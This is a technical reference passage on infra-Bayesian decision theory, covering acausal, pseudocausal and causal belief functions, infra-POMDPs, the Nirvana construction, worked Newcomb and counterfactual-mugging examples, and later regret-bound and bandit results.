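For each of three classes of belief function, Appel found a set of states large enough to represent every member of the class. Let u_π(ψ) be the 1-update of ψ on the histories that π can produce. For a deterministic environment e, let π·e be the history that results when π plays against e, and let push_π and pull_π be the pushforward and pullback along the function e ↦ π·e. Let D be the third-person static belief, and let ⋀ denote intersection.

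| | Acausal | Pseudocausal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | a policy, with a destiny it can produce | a destiny | a deterministic environment |
| Condition on Θ | only the five above | u_π′(Θ(π))(U) ≥ Θ(π′)(U) for all π, π′ and U | Θ(π′) = push_π′(⋀_π pull_π(Θ(π))) for all π′ |
| From Θ to D | D = ⊤⋉Θ | D = ⊤⋉Θ, then forget the policy | D = ⋀_π pull_π(Θ(π)) |
| From D to Θ(π) | update D on the policy π, then forget the policy | u_π(D) | push_π(D) |

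Theorems 2, 3 and 5 state that the square commutes for every acausal, pseudocausal and causal belief function respectively. All three hold for utilities in [0,1] with the 1-update, and for real-valued utilities with the ∞-update.

In the acausal case, ⊤ is total uncertainty about the policy, so D(f) is the infimum over π of Θ(π)(h ↦ f(π, h)). Updating on a policy π′ replaces f by 1 wherever the policy is not π′. Every term of the infimum except the one for π′ then takes the maximum value, so the update gives Θ(π′).

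If the state doesn't include the policy, D(U) is the infimum over π of Θ(π)(U), and applying the update u_π′ gives the infimum over π of u_π′(Θ(π))(U). The term for π = π′ is Θ(π′)(U), because Θ(π′) doesn't depend on histories that π′ can't produce. So the round trip recovers Θ(π′) if and only if no other term is smaller, which is the pseudocausal condition.

Appel interpreted u_π′(Θ(π)) as the agent's prospects if the world predicts π but the agent follows π′. Histories on which the two policies agree unfold as usual, and those on which the agent contradicts the prediction become ⊥. The pseudocausal condition then means that a misprediction never leaves the agent worse off than a correct prediction. With the ∞-update, the condition is weaker. It means roughly that what happens to the agent cannot depend on what it would do in situations of probability zero.

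In the infra-POMDP for this class, the hidden state is a destiny, say the action a, the observation o and then the rest of the history h. If the agent takes action a, it observes o and the state becomes h. Any other action leads to ⊥, so the agent influences the world by making bad destinies contradictory. The acausal version has the same transitions but also keeps a policy in the state, and recovering Θ(π) also requires updating the starting state on π.

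Causal belief functions use intersections where the other two classes use unions. A destiny fits only some policies, while an environment gives an observation after any action, so no action leads to ⊥. Each Θ(π) therefore gives separate information about the same environment, and intersecting the pullbacks combines this information.

An equivalent version of the causal condition is easier to check. Let each policy π have its own utility function U_π, and let averages be taken over any probability distribution on policies. The condition requires that if the average of U_π(π·e) is at most U(π′·e) for every environment e, then the average of Θ(π)(U_π) is at most Θ(π′)(U).

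### What the round trip forgets

The theorems cover every belief function in the class, but they cover a third-person belief D only if converting it to first-person form and back returns D. For the acausal class, Appel interpreted this condition as requiring D to be a system of counterfactuals, which describes what would happen under each policy but contains no prediction of which policy the agent will follow.

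Two of the three cosmic-ray beliefs fail this test. Converting the single distribution over "left" and "right with a ray" to first-person form and back gives

min(0.999f_left + 0.001, 0.001f_ray + 0.999),

which values the constant 0 at 0.001, whereas the original valued it at 0. The belief made of two certainties comes back unchanged. The third belief, which led to the intended answer, also comes back with a value of 0.001 for the constant 0, because neither of its distributions makes an action certain.

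Causal hypotheses lose a different kind of information. Suppose the agent takes one of two actions and then sees observation 1 or 2, each with probability 0.5 whatever it did. Appel pointed out that two different mixtures of deterministic environments produce this:

- an even mixture of "always 1" and "always 2";
- an even mixture of "the observation copies the action" and "the observation is the opposite of the action".

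No policy can distinguish the two mixtures, so they have the same belief function. With real-valued utilities, converting either mixture to first-person form and back yields the set of all distributions on the line between the two. That set is the largest belief about environments that has the same observable consequences, just as an inframeasure is the largest set that gives the same expectations.

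On the range [0,1], the intersection may contain minimal a-measures with arbitrarily large weights, in which case it isn't an infradistribution. In the proof, Appel discards those whose weights are too large, which leaves the belief function unchanged.

### Which infra-POMDPs produce which beliefs

The square theorems use specially built states. Theorems 4 and 6 instead start from an infra-POMDP with any set of states and concern the belief function that results when policies interact with it.

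Theorem 4 shows that a regular transition rule always gives a pseudocausal Θ that meets every belief-function condition except possibly normalisation, which rescaling and shifting can restore. This is consistent with Theorem 2, which gives an infra-POMDP for every acausal belief function, because the acausal conversion updates the starting state on the policy before anything happens, while in Theorem 4 the policy has an effect only through its actions.

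Theorem 6 adds the assumption that the transition rule is crisp, so it returns a set of probability distributions for every state and action. The resulting Θ is causal and already normalised, because crisp transitions leave constants unchanged. In the proof, an imaginary adversary chooses a distribution from the relevant set after every possible past. Any complete plan for these choices is an ordinary probabilistic environment, and the available plans are the same whichever policy the agent follows. Each such environment is a mixture of deterministic ones. The argument fails if an action can lead to ⊥, because ⊥ is not a set of probability distributions and no choice of observation corresponds to it.

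### Two predictors

The following calculations are original to this reference and use Appel's definitions. Appel's histories start with an action, but in both problems the agent sees something before it chooses, so each problem begins with a dummy action that has only one option.

Exact transparent Newcomb is the earlier transparent-box problem with a predictor that never errs. The agent again takes both boxes if the first is empty, so its remaining choice is what to do if the box is full:

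- If it would take one box, it is certain to see a full box and get 0.9.
- If it would take both, it is certain to see an empty box and get 0.1.

This is an acausal belief function. The test for pseudocausality starts with the belief for "take both" and updates it on the histories that "take one box if full" could produce. The only history in that belief is an empty box followed by taking both, which the one-boxing policy could also produce. The update therefore leaves the belief unchanged, with a value of 0.1, below the required 0.9. The ∞-update gives the same result, since no weight lies outside the event. As in 2020, the obstacle is that a wrongly predicted one-boxer never sees the full box. The belief function isn't causal either, because an environment must fix the first observation before the two policies differ.

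In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent to pay. On heads it gives the agent a prize if the agent would have paid on tails. Here are some possible utilities:

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| refuse | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

This belief function isn't causal. Under any belief about environments, a utility function that is 1 if the first observation is "heads, with a prize" and 0 otherwise would have the same value for both policies, because they have not yet acted differently at that point. Under this belief function, its value is 0.5 for paying and 0 for refusing.

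The pseudocausal condition holds under the ∞-update. Each policy's distribution gives probability 0.5 to a history that the other policy cannot produce, so the update discards the distribution and returns infinity.

Under the 1-update, the condition fails. Let U be 1 if the agent wins the prize or pays on tails, and 0 otherwise. An agent that pays gets 1 if the predictor expects it to pay. If the predictor expects it to refuse, the agent gets 0 on heads and contradicts the prediction on tails, for an average of 0.5.

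The failure requires an unusual utility function. With the utilities in the table, an agent that pays after the predictor expected a refusal gets 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, which is more than 0.5. Misprediction can't hurt the paying agent in any version where paying lowers utility and the utility without a prize is the same on heads and tails. But the definition covers every utility function, so this belief function isn't pseudocausal on the range [0,1].

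Appel used counterfactual mugging to correct a draft summary of the post for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI-safety research. The draft said that using histories alone as states "still precludes acausal influence". Appel replied that pseudocausal problems still contain a kind of non-causal influence, and that counterfactual mugging could easily be written as one. Appel also gave the example of XOR blackmail, in which a demand for money arrives if either a disaster has happened or the agent would pay, but not both, and said that only transparent Newcomb needed the acausal class. The summary's author changed the passage to say that the setup allows some kinds of acausal influence but not others. Appel's reply didn't specify an update rule, and its claim about counterfactual mugging is correct as stated only for the ∞-update.

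If the states are environments, the transparent version of Newcomb's problem cannot occur, but the ordinary version can, contrary to what the draft implied. In the ordinary version the agent sees the contents only after choosing, so an environment that returns 0.9 for taking one box and 0.1 for taking both gives the right belief function. Ordinary Newcomb is therefore causal in Appel's sense, even though its story involves a predictor.

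Another disagreement was about ordinary Bayesianism, where the summary's author thought a distribution over histories was equivalent to a distribution over environments. Appel objected that an environment can interact with any policy, whereas a distribution over histories does not take a policy as input. In infra-Bayesianism, one can collect the distributions an environment produces under different policies into a single set, and the agent's actions then rule some of them out. The summary's author accepted the correction.

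## Converting between classes of hypothesis, and what later work has used

The causal class suits algorithms best because its environments return an ordinary observation for every action, but many of the decision problems that motivated the theory are not causal. Appel's April 2021 post therefore ends by converting acausal hypotheses to pseudocausal ones, and pseudocausal hypotheses to causal ones. The second conversion loses nothing. The first can drastically change a policy's value, but Appel found a condition that rules this out.

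### Nirvana as a state

In the pseudocausal infra-POMDP, the hidden state is a destiny, and an action that contradicts it leads to ⊥. Theorem 6 does not cover this transition rule, because ⊥ is not a set of probability distributions. Appel replaced ⊥ with an extra state, Nirvana, which has its own observation and which the agent never leaves. For a destiny that starts with action a and observation o and continues with h, the new rule is:

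| State | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| destiny a, o, h | a | either observation o and state h, or Nirvana |
| destiny a, o, h | any other | Nirvana |
| Nirvana | any | Nirvana |

"Either … or" stands for a set containing both certainties and their mixtures. Every entry is now a set of probability distributions, so the resulting belief function Θ_c is causal by Theorem 6.

The utility function now provides the reward for contradicting a destiny, which the transition rule provided before. Let U_N be 1 on every history that reaches Nirvana and equal to U on all other histories. By Theorem 7, if Θ is pseudocausal, then Θ_c(π)(U_N) = Θ(π)(U) for every policy π and every U with values in [0,1].

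To see why, fix a policy π′ and a destiny h. If π′ can produce h, the possible outcomes are h itself and histories that break off into Nirvana. The latter are worth 1, so the worst case is U(h). If π′ cannot produce h, every outcome ends in Nirvana and is worth 1. The agent therefore uses U on the histories π′ can produce and 1 elsewhere, which is exactly a 1-update:

Θ_c(π′)(U_N) = inf over π of u_π′(Θ(π))(U).

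The pseudocausal condition says that no term here is smaller than Θ(π′)(U), and the term for π = π′ equals it.

Appel gave two other constructions of the same Θ_c. One adds the Nirvana histories to the belief function directly. The other replaces each destiny with the set of environments that "defend" it, meaning that they follow the destiny and respond to any deviation with Nirvana forever. All this still works with real-valued utilities, provided Nirvana has infinite utility. Nirvana, an imaginary outcome that needed special rules in 2020, is now an ordinary state that the agent values highly.

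### Letting the predictor be wrong

An acausal hypothesis can contain a predictor that is never wrong about the agent's policy. To make the hypothesis pseudocausal, Appel takes the third-person belief about policies and destinies and forgets the policy. In first-person form, the new belief function is

Θ_p(π′)(U) = inf over π of u_π′(Θ(π))(U).

The right-hand side is the same as before, but Θ no longer has to be pseudocausal, so the smallest term may come from a policy other than π′. The agent must now allow for a world where π was predicted even though the agent follows π′. By Theorem 8, Θ_p is always pseudocausal, and the first-person and third-person versions of the conversion agree. The theorem does not establish that policies keep their values.

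In Appel's example of the loss, an agent has died in Egypt and Anubis judges it. If he favours the agent, it goes to the afterlife; if not, the monster Ammit devours it. Anubis decides entirely by what he predicts the agent would do in an afterlife situation that has only a tiny probability ε of arising. The conversion allows him to predict wrongly. If he does, the agent probably gets devoured, and its chance of proving him wrong adds only about ε to its expected utility, so a good policy can look terrible.

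Two things would help. The misprediction could matter less, or the agent could care less about ordinary outcomes relative to the 1 it gets for a contradiction. Appel combined them in a condition called *x-pseudocausality*, for a number x above 0 and at most 1:

u_π′(Θ(π))(U) ≥ Θ(π′)(min(U, x)) for all π, π′ and U.

This is the pseudocausal condition with the utility function on the right-hand side capped at x, and setting x = 1 recovers the original condition. Proposition 3 follows almost immediately. If U never exceeds x, the cap has no effect, so no misprediction can lower the value of a policy, and Θ_p(π)(U) = Θ(π)(U).

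For belief functions whose values are sets of probability distributions, Proposition 2 gives an equivalent condition that is easier to check. For every π and π′, and every distribution μ in Θ(π),

μ(h incompatible with π′) ≥ x · inf over ν in Θ(π′) of d_TV(μ, ν).

Here d_TV is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The left side is the agent's chance of contradicting a false prediction. The infimum on the right measures how much the false prediction changes what happens. An agent with utilities between 0 and x loses at most x times that distance, and the condition makes the chance of a contradiction large enough to offset the loss.

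### Transparent Newcomb with an unreliable predictor

A calculation original to this reference shows the size of the effect. Take the transparent-box problem again, now with a predictor that errs 10% of the time and these utilities:

| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 0.9 | 0 |
| Agent takes both | 0.91 | 0.01 |

The policy of taking one box if it is full and both if it is empty is worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.811 under the acausal hypothesis.

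After the conversion, the worst case is a predictor that expects the agent always to take both boxes. The box is then full only 10% of the time. When the box is full, the agent takes one box, contrary to the prediction, and gets 1. Otherwise it gets 0.01. The policy's value falls to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109.

The agent still picks this policy, because always taking both is worth 0.1 before and after the conversion. But its lead over always taking both has shrunk from 0.711 to 0.009, so the agent would now accept a sure 0.2 to walk away.

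The total variation condition determines how far to scale the utilities down. If the predictor expects "always take both", the agent has a 0.1 chance of contradicting it. The predicted and correct distributions share only a 0.1 probability of an empty box followed by taking both, so the distance between them is 0.9. The ratio of the chance of contradiction to this distance is 1/9. No other pair of policies gives a lower ratio, so x = 1/9. Dividing all the utilities by ten brings the highest to 0.091, below the bound. The false prediction is then worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.1009, so it is no longer the worst case, and the policy keeps its full value of 0.0811.

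For an error rate ε of at most one half, x = ε/(1 − ε). As the predictor improves, x goes to 0, so no rescaling makes Proposition 3 apply to the exact version of the problem. Counterfactual mugging is much milder, with x = 1/2, because each policy has a 0.5 chance of contradicting the other's prediction and the two distributions are at the maximum distance of 1.

Scaling utilities down has a drawback, which Appel described as turning a dial towards diagonalisation. In the earlier example of a mixed prior, a disastrous action was worth 0.1, too little for an agent with ordinary utilities up to 1 to choose it. If the same agent divides its utilities by ten, no ordinary outcome is worth more than 0.1, so the disastrous action, still worth 0.1, is at least as good as any ordinary outcome.

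### When Nirvana pays by the round

U_N is also awkward because it isn't continuous. A history that reaches Nirvana in round one million is worth 1, however little it would have been worth otherwise. Standard reinforcement learning instead adds up rewards over time, multiplying a reward n rounds away by γⁿ for some γ below 1. One of the five directions for further work that Appel listed in 2021 was to give the agent a reward of 1 in every round after it reaches Nirvana.

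Appel later proved a result of this kind. It measures the distance between two histories as γⁿ, where n is the first round in which they differ, and the distance between two distributions as the least cost of moving probability from one to the other. If rewards lie between 0 and x, the condition compares

- x times the distance from the mispredicted distribution to the nearest correct one, and
- the discounted reward the agent expects from Nirvana, given when its behaviour departs from the prediction.

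Suppose that, as γ approaches 1, the second quantity is at least as large as the first in the limit, uniformly over all pairs of policies. Then the largest gap between any policy's value under the acausal hypothesis and its value under the causal conversion shrinks to 0. A predictor that acts today on what the agent would do in the far future can fail this condition even if the agent is sure to reach that future, because discounting gives almost no weight to the chance to contradict the prediction. Appel thought this sensible, since an agent would also find it hard to learn from consequences so far from the action.

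### Structure: causality, games and the missing agent

Other work considered causality conditions of different strengths. Under *semicausality*, learning more about how a policy behaves in the future gives no extra information about what happens now. Appel's unfinished results linked it to infra-POMDPs whose transitions need not be crisp. *Supercausality* is stronger than causality and seemed to lie between models with hidden states and models without them. In ordinary probability, any POMDP can be replaced by a model that predicts the next observation from the visible history alone. A preliminary finding was that with sets of distributions, hidden states appear to allow observable behaviour that no such model reproduces. No published treatment of semicausality or supercausality seems to have followed by December 2026.

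Kosoy had also noticed that infra-POMDPs resemble two-player games with imperfect information, with the environment as the second player. Appel hoped to derive equilibria between several agents from Kleene's fixed-point theorem, and later used it to prove a result about a single infrakernel. If the infrakernel is applied repeatedly, starting from total uncertainty about the state, the belief narrows to a limit. For a Markov chain with a single stationary distribution, the limit is that distribution. The result is a tool for a theory of equilibria, but it does not yet show how several learning agents would reach an equilibrium.

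The hardest of the five directions was to build a proper third-person view. The states in the square theorems consist of the agent's policies, actions and observations, and the theorems assume an immortal agent with a perfect memory. Appel wanted hypotheses about a world in which the agent might die or misremember, with the first-person view derived from them. Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, from late 2021, is the nearest attempt. Its hypotheses are joint beliefs about the physical world and the outputs of programs, and the agent locates itself by asking which programs the world is running. It uses a new construction instead of extending Appel's square.

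Appel also found an obstacle to recovering dynamics from a static belief. An ordinary joint distribution over X and Y always splits into a distribution over X and a rule for Y given X, but an infradistribution sometimes does not. For a crisp infradistribution, Appel proved that there is a smallest one among the larger beliefs that do split, so one can still recover a rule but loses some information.

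### Learning from sets of distributions

In 2021, Appel described the long-term goal as finding classes of infra-POMDPs that an agent can learn, and bounding its *regret*, the reward it loses while learning. Tian and colleagues had just independently proved the first such results in a paper on Markov games. A later LessWrong post described the conditions for learnability as still wide open. A commenter replied that an absence of traps should be enough, for example when time is divided into episodes and nothing carries over between them.

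Progress came in roughly that setting. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies an agent that repeatedly picks one of several options, or "arms", and describes its uncertainty by credal sets, which are closed convex sets of probability distributions. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, generalised this. Their model M assigns each action a credal set of distributions over observations. In every round, nature may choose any distribution from the set, even in response to what the agent has done before. The regret over T rounds is

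T · (the best worst-case reward under M) − (the expected total reward),

for the worst environment that obeys M. Several models can be true at once, and an agent with low regret against all of them earns on average about as much as the most favourable true model guarantees, or more. This is the kind of learning that Kosoy's example of the even-numbered bits called for.

In the version with episodes, an "action" is a whole policy for one episode and an "observation" is everything that happens in it. M then has the same form as one of Appel's belief functions, restricted to crisp values and a finite horizon. The definition allows for a predictor that reads the policy, although Appel and Kosoy motivate it with applications to household robots, self-driving cars and stock trading.

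For episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, they proved a regret bound of H√(S³AT) over T episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), so the new one is better when T is large. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient. The problem is equivalent to a zero-sum game in which one player picks actions and the other picks distributions, which gives some support to the link with games that Kosoy had suggested.

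Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, studied which of these problems a computer can solve in reasonable time. In their main case, arms and outcomes are points in Euclidean balls, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the average outcome. A polynomial-time learner achieves regret of about √T, and no learner can do better by more than logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak had reached a bound of T^(2/3), which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved to √T. Small changes, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, make the problem NP-hard. In several of these cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis.

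All three papers use crisp beliefs. They need neither the constant b nor ⊥, because they compare the learner's reward with a fixed guarantee, and the learner does not have to carry utility from excluded branches through an infra-Bayesian update. In Appel's terms, the episodic result concerns crisp transition rules, the kind Theorem 6 covers.

### An agent that stores a-measures

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the general form. Its program represents a belief by a finite set of a-measures and keeps only the corners of the set, which are enough to find a worst case. After each observation, it applies the 2020 updating rule and then rescales. The paper cites the 2020 posts but not Appel's April 2021 post, and the program uses neither Nirvana nor any conversion between classes.

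Their most informative experiment has two arms, one giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1000. The reported regrets are consistent with a 1% chance of this loss and runs of 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to the world being risky and plans for the worse case. The Bayesian agents in the table below start with a fixed probability that the world is risky. All the agents choose whichever arm currently looks best.

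| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent matches a Bayesian with the right prior and avoids the disastrous losses of one with a very wrong prior, but its caution leads to high regret in mostly safe worlds. Pulling the worse arm 100 times gives a regret of 40, so a median regret of 39.6 means the agent almost never used the better one. A Bayesian also needs quite an extreme prior to suffer the disastrous losses. If the better arm has a 1% chance of losing 1000 in risky worlds, its expected reward is 0.7 − 10q for an agent that gives those worlds probability q. This falls below the worse arm's 0.3 once q passes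 4%, so a moderately cautious Bayesian that had identified the better arm would avoid it too.

The same program takes one box in Newcomb's problem whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 55%, which is optimal for the payoffs used. This result is weaker evidence for the theory because the researchers gave the agent the payoff table and the predictor's accuracy. It had nothing to learn, and any agent that compared the expected reward of each policy would have chosen the same way. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent handles only small, stateless problems and that its regret still grows linearly.

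### Relevance and readability

In a critical review of infra-Bayesianism, David Matolcsi doubted that the theory would describe the AI systems that matter most. Matolcsi could easily imagine the first AI capable of ending the world being rather incoherent, and expected real agents to approximate the infra-Bayesian ideal at best. Matolcsi reported Kosoy's guess that treating real systems as approximations would still yield useful insights. The experiments so far cannot settle this, since they test agents built to follow the theory.

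The work is also hard to read. Appel warned that the April 2021 post was "really long" and suggested going through it with someone else. He later asked for volunteers to help write and test exercises. One LessWrong commenter wrote that an agent can't simply update every distribution in a set, but said they had forgotten why.

Newer introductions begin with more basic material. Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (May 2025) explains why no prior can cover every environment and what goes wrong when the true one is missing. Kosoy and Pathak refer readers to a "tiny introduction" to imprecise beliefs that David Dalrymple published in July 2026. A newcomer can now understand the bandit results using ordinary sets of distributions, but still needs the older, more difficult posts for the theorems about ⊥ and Nirvana.
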